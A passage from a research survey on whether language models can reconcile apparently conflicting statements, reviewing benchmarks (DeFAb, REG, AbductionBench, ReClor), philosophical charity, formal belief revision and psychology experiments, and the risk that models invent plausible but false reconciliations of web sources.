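where *W* contains *q* and the predictions about those similar cases. The model sees the cases but not which of them belong in *W*. Cooper and colleagues are still building these tasks and have not yet tested models on them.

### What goes wrong in DeFAb

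The released test has 336 tasks, only 36 of which are revisions. Cooper and colleagues ran six models on all of them with two styles of prompt, and two models solved every task with both styles. A simple search program also solved every task, and it never needed more than an exception for a single case.

The other four models failed on 1,054 of 2,688 attempts. In 652 of these failures, the model did not give an answer in the required form, and in 366 it reached the limit on output length. Only the remaining 36 were valid edits that missed their target, so bad reasoning was seldom the cause. When a model produced a valid exception, it never removed a conclusion that should have been kept.

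In an earlier version of the study, which used 35 revision tasks and older models, scores depended heavily on the prompt. GPT-5.2 solved 7.9% of the revision tasks when it answered directly and 87.1% when it reasoned step by step, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 23.6% to 9.3%. Cooper and Velasquez also read both models' wrong answers on a harder set of 235 tasks. When asked directly for an exception that would block the theory's conclusion that a bird called Opus flies, the models typically replied that Opus is a bird, which is the fact that had led to that conclusion. When Claude reasoned step by step, it traced the source of the problem correctly but usually ended without an answer the program could read.

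The earlier version also reports that models score between 15% and 22% when the theory is in ordinary English, compared with 73% to 94% in more formal notations. This drop would matter a great deal for reconciliation, which happens in ordinary language. But most of it may come from the program that translated English answers back into logic, which recovered at most 34% of the *correct* answers in any subject and none of them in law.

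The evidence of a weakness was more convincing when several predictions failed at once. Reasoning step by step, a version of DeepSeek-R1 solved 98.9% of tasks with long chains of rules, but only 59.0% of tasks where it had to handle two or three contradicted predictions together.

A separate set of tasks requires a new concept instead of an exception. The experimenters delete a condition from a mathematical theorem, which makes the theorem false, and the model has to invent a condition that makes it true again. Claude Opus 4.7 produced a working condition for 8 of 26 theorems. Seven of these matched a known concept or a lightly disguised version of one, and the eighth restated the theorem's conclusion, much as a weak model in REG repeats the hypothesis. Cooper and Velasquez count none of the eight as new. That is a fair measure of originality but a harsh measure of explanation, since a known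 condition can repair a theorem as well as a new one can.

### Choosing an explanation and writing one

In REG, a model has to think of an explanation, while in many other tests it only has to pick one. AbductionBench includes two datasets that come in both forms. On ART, the average score was 84.5% for choosing an explanation and 38.2% for writing one. On e-CARE, which covers everyday causes and effects, the averages were 82.8% and 47.5%. Salimi and colleagues conclude that proposing an explanation is harder than recognising one.

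They are probably right, but these figures exaggerate the difference. A model that guesses between two explanations will be right half the time, but an explanation it writes has to match the reference answer. The judge might therefore reject an explanation in which the couple went hiking instead of cycling.

The survey used a different measure and found almost the reverse. An LLM judge rated GPT-5.4's explanations of ART items better than the human reference 71.3% of the time. When choosing between explanations, GPT-5.4 scored 87.2%, a little below the human average of 91.4%.

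Medical diagnosis offers a fairer comparison, because the survey scored ranking diseases and naming them in nearly the same way. GPT-5.4 had the right disease among its top three 98.7% of the time when it ranked a list of candidates, and 63.0% when it had to name the diseases itself. Having to come up with the candidates evidently makes the task harder, though some of the gap may come from strict matching of disease names, and a list also shows which diseases are possible.

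Choosing between two short explanations seems to need little reasoning. Jev, the decision model that writes no text, scored 86.7% on ART and 88.0% on e-CARE, about the same as much larger language models.

ReClor, a 2020 dataset of reading questions from admission tests for law and business schools, includes a type of question that resembles reconciliation more closely than anything in ART. In these "explain or resolve" questions, a short passage describes a puzzling discrepancy, and the student picks the fact that best accounts for it. Suppose a town lowered its speed limit and the number of recorded accidents then rose. If the town had also started requiring drivers to report minor collisions, both statements could be true and the lower limit might still have made the roads safer.

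A model that picks the new reporting rule has recognised a reconciling fact, but it has not had to think of one, and every question is certain to have one. The wrong options can also test whether the model can reject a fact that is relevant to the accidents but leaves the discrepancy unexplained, which REG does not test. Good results on these questions would show that a model can judge a reconciliation, which is useful for an LLM judge, but not that it can produce one.

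### Is the difficulty specific to conflicts?

Some evidence suggests that models are generally weak at abduction. The survey pooled results from three studies and found a median accuracy of 42.5% on abductive tasks, compared with 80.0% on deductive ones. This is only a rough indication, because the datasets differed in much more than the type of reasoning.

Models are also slow to replace an explanation they have already given. In one AbductionBench task, a model receives evidence about a cyberattack in four to six instalments and names the likely culprit after each. In 78.5% of 400 attempts, it named the same culprit every time. It moved from a wrong first answer to a correct final one in only seven attempts. The models ran with reasoning off or at minimum, and they might have reconsidered more often with more reasoning.

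Six of the models in AbductionBench were also tested on REG, which allows a more direct comparison. The table shows their scores on choosing an explanation in ART, writing one in UNcommonsense, and reconciling two statements in REG. The scores in the first two columns come from prompts that asked for a direct answer, and those in the last column come from runs with thinking mode off.

| Model | ART, choosing, % | UNcommonsense, writing, % | REG, % |
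|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 88.0 | 78.7 | 35.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 91.3 | 66.0 | 45.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 90.0 | 74.7 | 44.1 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 82.0 | 73.3 | 13.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 71.3 | 48.7 | 13.3 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 65.3 | 34.7 | 18.5 |

Every model did worst on REG, often by a wide margin. AbductionBench used only 50 items per dataset, so its scores could be off by more than ten points, but an error of that size wouldn't account for most of the gaps. Gemma 4 E4B, for example, wrote acceptable explanations of unlikely outcomes nearly three quarters of the time, so it clearly has no general inability to explain things.

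The table does not prove that the conflict causes the difficulty, because the tests also differ in scoring. Most of Gemma 4 E4B's failures on REG were coherent but ineffective, and some of these might have passed a judge that checked only for agreement with a reference.

Thinking mode raised every model's REG score, but on UNcommonsense a prompt to reason step by step left Luna's score unchanged and lowered the other seven models' scores. Apart from the difference in prompts, a possible reason is that reconciliation needs more checking, since an explanation has to fit two conflicting statements.

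DeFAb suggests that models can manage this kind of checking when everything relevant is written down. Given every rule, the models that gave readable answers could withdraw one conclusion and keep the others. In the coffee example, the two sentences seem to conflict because people seldom buy what they hate, but neither sentence states that expectation. The model first has to identify it and then find a situation in which it fails. This may be what makes apparent contradictions hard, though no experiment has isolated it.

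Combining REG with δ-NLI could help show whether the conflict itself causes models to fail. The experimenters would take pairs that the judge labels neutral and pairs it labels contradictory, ask the same models for an explanation that makes each hypothesis likely, and apply the same two conditions to both. If models succeeded on the neutral pairs and failed on the contradictory ones, the conflict would be the likely cause. If they failed on both, the problem would be writing an explanation strong enough to satisfy the judge. Offering the models several ready-made explanations for the same pairs, as in the law-school questions, would show whether they can recognise a reconciliation they failed to write.

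## When to reconcile and when to reject a statement

A model that can reconcile two statements still has to decide whether it should. Chan and colleagues call reconciliation a hallmark of intelligence and point to its use in conversation, science and law. The case for trying it before rejecting anything has three premises:

1. Many apparent conflicts come from missing context.
2. Rejecting a true statement loses information.
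3. People can check a good explanation, so a wrong guess need not do lasting harm.

### Charity in conversation, translation and law

Chan and colleagues give the example of a friend who claims to love French food but avoids the local French restaurants. Few listeners would conclude that he is wrong about his tastes, since he may like only home cooking, or he may be unable to afford the restaurants and reluctant to admit it. They connect the example to the work of the philosophers Paul Grice, W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson, and to a rule of legal interpretation.

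Grice argued in *Logic and Conversation* (1975) that people in a conversation expect each other to be truthful, informative and relevant. When a remark seems to fall short, the listener looks for a possible meaning that would meet these expectations. In one of his examples, a driver who has run out of petrol hears that there is a garage round the corner. The remark is relevant only if the garage may be open, so the driver infers that the speaker thinks it is. Grice also pointed out that speakers sometimes break these expectations quietly and are then likely to mislead.

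In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagines a linguist translating an unknown language without a dictionary. If the translation has people sincerely asserting plain logical contradictions, Quine thought it more likely that the translation is bad than that the people are so foolish. In the 1970s, Davidson went further and argued that nobody can work out what other people mean without assuming that most of their beliefs are true. This "principle of charity" applies to a person's beliefs as a whole, so individual beliefs can still be mistaken.

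In Davidson's example, a companion sees a ketch sail past and calls it a yawl, a similar boat with its rear mast in a different place. He may have misjudged where the mast was. But if his eyesight is good and he had a clear view, he more likely uses the word "yawl" differently. Whether to reject his statement or reinterpret it depends on evidence about how well he could see.

Under the legal canon of harmonious reading, which Antonin Scalia and Bryan Garner describe in *Reading Law* (2012), judges should interpret the provisions of a statute or contract as compatible whenever the text allows it. Scalia and Garner add that when it doesn't, a specific provision prevails over a general one, much as "penguins do not fly" prevails over "birds fly". If two provisions are equally general, were enacted together and cannot be reconciled, neither takes effect.

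All of these principles apply to statements from one source, such as a speaker or a legislature, and there is some reason to expect one source to be consistent. There is no such reason to expect two websites by different authors to agree. A reader can charitably assume that both authors meant something sensible, but one of them may still be wrong. Charity is therefore a reason to check whether the two pages use a word in the same sense, but not to assume that both are right.

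### Missing context, lost information and checking

The search results that Cattan and colleagues collected give some idea of how often sources differ because context is missing. Among the queries on which the sources disagreed, the answers were compatible in 39% of cases, and some pages were out of date in another 21%. These shares would change with a different choice of queries, but they suggest that a model should not assume an error whenever two pages differ.

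Some pages only appear to answer the same question. For the query "Where do peaches come from?", several pages named China, while another praised the peaches from a farm in California. The California page is clearly about where to find good peaches today. As with the Toyota dates, the full text contained the missing context, which supports reading further before inventing an explanation.

Rejecting a statement can lose information, but keeping a false one can be harmful. If one page gives a safe dose of a medicine as 10 milligrams and another gives 100 because of a misprint, an explanation that treats both doses as correct could hurt someone. How much risk a model should take to preserve a statement depends on what the user will do with the answer.

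Checking an explanation of how two conflicting statements can both be true requires evidence beyond the statements themselves. *Reasoning about possibilities* gives the example of a pilot who fell from a plane and did not die. People suggest that the plane was on the ground, that he landed in a deep snowdrift, or that he was already dead. All three explanations fit the statements, so without further evidence, such as an accident report, a reader can only judge how plausible each one sounds.

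People are not very good at that judgment. In two experiments, Legrenzi and Johnson-Laird (2005) asked participants to rate explanations for inconsistencies. Participants rated a cause together with its effect as more probable than the cause alone, which is impossible:

P(cause and effect) ≤ P(cause)

*Causal reasoning with mental models* describes a similar result about a gun that did not fire when someone pulled the trigger. People thought it more probable that someone had unloaded the gun *and so* there were no bullets in it than that either claim alone was true. Added detail makes a story more convincing but less likely to be true. Sounding good is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is correct.

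### Giving up as little as possible

The main alternative to trying to reconcile statements first is to give up no more beliefs than necessary. This approach comes from the formal study of belief revision, which began with a 1985 paper by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson on how a reasoner should change a set of beliefs after learning something that contradicts it.

Gärdenfors illustrated the idea with a bank. Someone believes that everybody in the bank after four o'clock was an employee, and that all employees are honest. Then compelling evidence shows that someone in the bank stole money during that time. One of the two beliefs has to go, but Gärdenfors thought it irrational to drop both, because that would lose information for no reason. In simplified form, the procedure is:

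1. Find the largest groups of old beliefs that are compatible with the new statement. In the bank example, each group contains one belief, either that only employees were present or that employees are honest.
2. Select the best group or groups, using some ranking of the beliefs, and keep what the selected groups have in common.
3. Add the new statement.

The usual formula for this is

*K* ∗ *p* = Cn((*K* ÷ ¬*p*) ∪ {*p*})

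where *K* is the set of old beliefs and *p* the new statement. *K* ÷ ¬*p* is what remains of *K* after the reasoner has removed just enough that it no longer implies that *p* is false. Cn stands for all the logical consequences of what is inside the brackets.

The advantage of this approach over storytelling is that a reasoner can't invent an accomplice or a secret tunnel, because the result contains only old beliefs, the new statement and what follows from them. But logic doesn't supply the ranking in step 2. If the two beliefs about the bank rank equally and the reasoner selects both groups, it loses both beliefs, because the groups have nothing in common. The original theory also requires the reasoner to accept every new statement, which would be a bad policy for a model reading web pages. *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2025) notes that later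 researchers have challenged that requirement.

Reconciling two statements can also be a minimal revision. "Cassie hates coffee" and "She buys coffee every day" contradict each other only if a reader also believes that people never buy what they hate. Giving up that belief is a minimal change that lets the reader keep both statements. The story about the coworkers then explains why the belief failed in Cassie's case.

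Marcelo Falappa, Gabriele Kern-Isberner and Guillermo Simari brought explanations into the formal theory in 2002. In their account, new information can arrive with a supporting explanation, and the reasoner does not have to accept either. Suppose someone who believes Tweety flies hears that it doesn't, asks why, and learns that Tweety is a penguin. The reasoner adds the claim and the explanation to the old beliefs, then removes whatever is needed to make the set consistent, which may include some of what was just added. If the strict rule that all birds fly is removed, it can be kept as a default. In this theory the explanation comes from the person making the claim, who may know the facts, whereas a model in REG has to make one up.

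### What people do with an inconsistency

Psychologists have tested whether people make minimal changes. *Domino effects in causal contradictions* (Khemlani and Johnson-Laird, 2015) describes an earlier study by the same researchers. Participants read that anyone bitten by a viper dies, and that someone was bitten but did not die. They were more likely to suggest an explanation, such as an antidote or heavy clothing, than a plain denial, such as that a viper's bite is not always deadly. They also chose explanations when they compared the two side by side.

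In *Temporal explanations help resolve temporal conflicts*, Kelly and Khemlani (2021) asked 50 people to choose what followed from sets of statements. In one problem, a concert ran from 9 pm to 11 pm, Ruthie arrived at 11:30, and she attended the concert. Across all the inconsistent problems, 82% of choices were explanations such as "The concert was delayed by two hours", 10% were denials such as "Ruthie did not attend the concert", and 8% were "Nothing follows". When the statements were consistent, participants chose an explanation only 22% of the time.

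Chan and colleagues cite Khemlani and Johnson-Laird's work as evidence that people reconcile conflicting information, but many of the explanations in that work do not keep every statement true. If the concert started two hours late, it did not run from 9 to 11. If heavy clothing protected the person, the viper never really bit them. The antidote reconciles the two statements, but only if "anyone bitten by a viper dies" describes what normally happens. The experiments show that people like to have a reason for the conflict, whether or not it keeps both statements true.

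In an earlier experiment, Kelly and Khemlani let people type their own answers, and some of the answers kept every statement. One participant wrote that Kiana "broke into the pharmacy after it closed", which explains how she could have picked up her medication after hours. Others changed the closing time instead. The analysis counted both kinds of answer as explanations, so it doesn't show how often people reconciled the statements.

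Vasileiou and colleagues ran three experiments on which beliefs people give up. In a typical problem, participants read that worried people find it difficult to concentrate, that a certain person is worried, and that this person concentrates without difficulty. When 62 participants explained such conflicts, 83% of the explanations that could be classified changed the general rule, for example by saying that some people cope well with worry, and 17% denied the particular fact. Another 60 people read explanations of this kind, supposedly from a trustworthy source, and then revised the statements. Of their revisions, 86% did more than change a particular fact.

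Vasileiou and colleagues call these revisions "non-minimal" because a general rule supports more conclusions than a single fact does. They acknowledge that standard belief revision would allow a reasoner to drop either one. Their third experiment is better evidence because it replaced each general rule with several specific statements, so the experimenters could count the changes. In the simplest problems, one change was enough, but the 60 participants made an average of 2.14. In the most complex problems, two were enough, but they made an average of 3.81.

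Khemlani and Johnson-Laird found that people reject even statements that nothing has contradicted. They gave 32 participants short descriptions of three events. In one, David places a book on a shelf, the shelf gives way and a vase breaks. Participants then learned that David had not put the book there. When each event led to the next, as here, only 21% still accepted the second event and 30% the third. When the three events were unrelated, such as a creak in a closet, a dripping tap and lawn sprinklers coming on, the figures were 80% and 100%.

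Participants had assumed that the book caused the shelf to collapse, although the text didn't mention a cause, and when they rejected the statement about the book, they also stopped believing that the shelf had collapsed. The unrelated events show that they hadn't just stopped trusting the description because it had been wrong once. A second experiment with 20 people had nearly the same result. A shelf can collapse for many reasons, so these participants probably rejected true information, which is what trying to reconcile statements first is supposed to prevent.

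*Motivated explanation* describes a 2004 theory in which a reasoner detects an inconsistency, withdraws a belief and then generates an explanation. In *Cognitive changes from explanations*, Khemlani and Johnson-Laird (2013) argued that people explain the inconsistency before they revise their beliefs. Two experiments supported this view, since people corrected inconsistent statements faster when they already had an explanation in mind. These findings don't show that explaining first leads to more accurate beliefs, because in most of these experiments the participants had to accept the new fact and there was no correct explanation to compare with theirs.

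### Explaining a false statement

*Hidden conflicts* (Khemlani and Johnson-Laird, 2012) reports five studies in which people who had explained an inconsistency were worse at detecting it afterwards. People who had only judged which of the events was more surprising showed no such effect. Explaining had led participants to read general claims as defaults, which allow exceptions.

If the explanation is correct, no longer seeing a conflict is not a failure, because someone who knows about the antidote has no reason to see one. But *Explanatory reasoning*, a summary of this line of research, warns that a plausible explanation, true or false, can hide an inconsistency. This weakens the premise about checking, because a false explanation may remove the sense of conflict that would have prompted someone to check it.

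People also explain conflicts that they could settle by doubting a source. Papakonstantinou, Leong and Lagnado (2024), in *Humans generate auxiliary hypotheses to resolve conflicts in observational data*, showed 119 people a personality sketch of a high-school student named Tom W. The sketch, based on psychological tests "of uncertain validity", described him as orderly, competitive and unsympathetic. Participants then learned that Tom was now training to teach disabled children. Only 8% of them questioned the sketch, while 75% added a new fact or connection, for example that Tom had a difficult childhood and wanted to help other children.

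They may have been right to do so, since an unsympathetic teenager can become a teacher. Participants were also far more willing to doubt the report in a scenario about the physical world, where 60% doubted it and 35% added something new. A second experiment, which varied how credible each of two conflicting reports was, is more worrying. In one scenario, an anonymous blog post accused a politician of corruption, and a respected news outlet then refuted the accusation with extensive evidence. When a weak source came first and a strong one second, 11 of the 29 participants still produced a new hypothesis to explain the conflict, and 10 rejected the weak source. The sample is small, and the experiment found no reliable effect of credibility in either direction.

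A language model could wrongly reconcile a false or outdated page with an accurate one by inventing an explanation. Suppose a bridge opened in 1932, but one website swaps the last two digits and gives the year as 1923. A model might explain that the bridge opened to pedestrians in 1923 and to cars in 1932. It could invent such an explanation for almost any two statements that don't logically contradict each other. Plausible explanations do more harm than outlandish ones because readers are less likely to question them.

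The tests described so far don't measure this risk in models, so the case for it rests on argument. CONFLICTS and RAMDocs both penalise a response that includes a false answer, but they don't measure whether the model invented facts to make that answer fit. The response saying that *Prison Break* premiered in April and came out in May shows that a model can accommodate a false page, but not how often this happens. REG scores don't measure plausibility or truth. Chan and colleagues expect later steps, such as further searches, to weed out bad explanations. They also note that the goals can conflict, because a more novel hypothesis may need to be less closely grounded in the available evidence.

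An experiment could measure the risk by showing a model a correct page next to an altered or outdated one, asking why they differ, and counting the answers that use unsupported claims to explain how both pages could be true. It would also include pairs that are compatible, because otherwise a model that never reconciled anything would get a perfect score.

### Weighing a coincidence against an error

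Two statements that are rarely true together may still both be true, because errors can be even rarer. Suppose that 100,000 people hate coffee and 2% of them buy it every day anyway. A café's payment records correctly list 90% of these people as daily buyers and mistakenly list 0.1% of the others. The records will list 1,800 of the 2,000 daily buyers and 98 of the other 98,000 people. If Cassie hates coffee and is listed as a daily buyer, the probability that she buys it every day is 1,800/1,898, or about 95%.

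Now replace the records with office gossip, which also identifies 90% of the real buyers but wrongly names 10% of everyone else. It names 1,800 real buyers and 9,800 other people, and the probability falls to 16%. The two sentences about Cassie are the same in both cases, but the first calls for an explanation and the second for doubt. The general formula is

P(true | reported) = *c* × *r* / [*c* × *r* + (1 − *c*) × *f*]

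where *c* is the probability that the second statement is true given that the first one is, *r* is how often the source reports it when it is true, and *f* is how often the source reports it when it is false. In a logical contradiction *c* is 0, so even a perfect source can't make both statements true. If *c* is 0.1% instead of 2%, the café's records leave the matter about even, at 47%.

The formula also shows that a story contributes little by itself. Thinking of the coworkers does not change how many coffee haters buy coffee. The story helps only if it reveals that such cases are more common than the reader had assumed, or if it suggests something to check, such as whether Cassie returns to the office with six cups.

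### Two studies, two witnesses and two web pages

Suppose one trial finds that a drug lowers blood pressure and another finds no clear effect. Most patients in the first trial were under 50, and most in the second were over 70. Age might explain the different results, but any two trials differ in something, such as age, country, dose or diet, so a model that looks for a difference will always find one.

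The results may not conflict. If the first trial measured a drop of 6 points and the second a drop of 2, each with a standard error of 2, then only the first is statistically significant. But the difference between them is 4 points, with a standard error of √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size, so there is no need to explain it by age.

The trials would be easier to reconcile if the drug's effect clearly differed between younger and older patients *within* a trial, ideally as the researchers had predicted, or if there were a known biological reason why the drug works less well with age. A reason to reject one result would be a flaw in how that trial assigned or measured its patients, or several larger trials in similar patients that all failed to reproduce it. Until such evidence exists, a model should report both results and offer age as a possible explanation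 for the difference.

Suppose one witness says a car turned left at a junction and another says it turned right. If they stood on opposite sides of the road and each described the turn from their own position, both are correct, and a map of their positions would confirm it. If they stood next to each other, that explanation fails. A model could still suggest that there were two cars, but it would need independent evidence of the second one, and matching descriptions of the number plate would count against it.

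Reasons to reject a witness's statement include a blocked view, poor light, contradictory camera footage, and an interest in misleading the police. Grice's assumption that speakers are cooperative is least reliable when a witness has something to hide. An invented reconciliation is also especially harmful in a police investigation, because the police might spend days looking for a car that never existed.

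One of Cattan and colleagues' queries asks how many countries have recognised same-sex marriage, and the pages give 35, 37 and 38. One page reaches 35 by counting 32 countries by 2022 and three more since. If the other totals come from later dates, every page may have been right when it was written. A model can reconcile the pages by explaining that the number grew over time, but someone who asks for the number today needs the latest correct figure, so the model has to reject the others as answers to that question.

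Comparing the lists of countries is a better way to check whether the pages are compatible than comparing dates alone, since a new page can repeat an old number and two authors may count territories differently. If the newer list contains every country on the older one, plus some whose laws changed in between, those changes explain the difference. If the newer list leaves out a country that never repealed its law, one of the lists contains a mistake that the dates can't explain.
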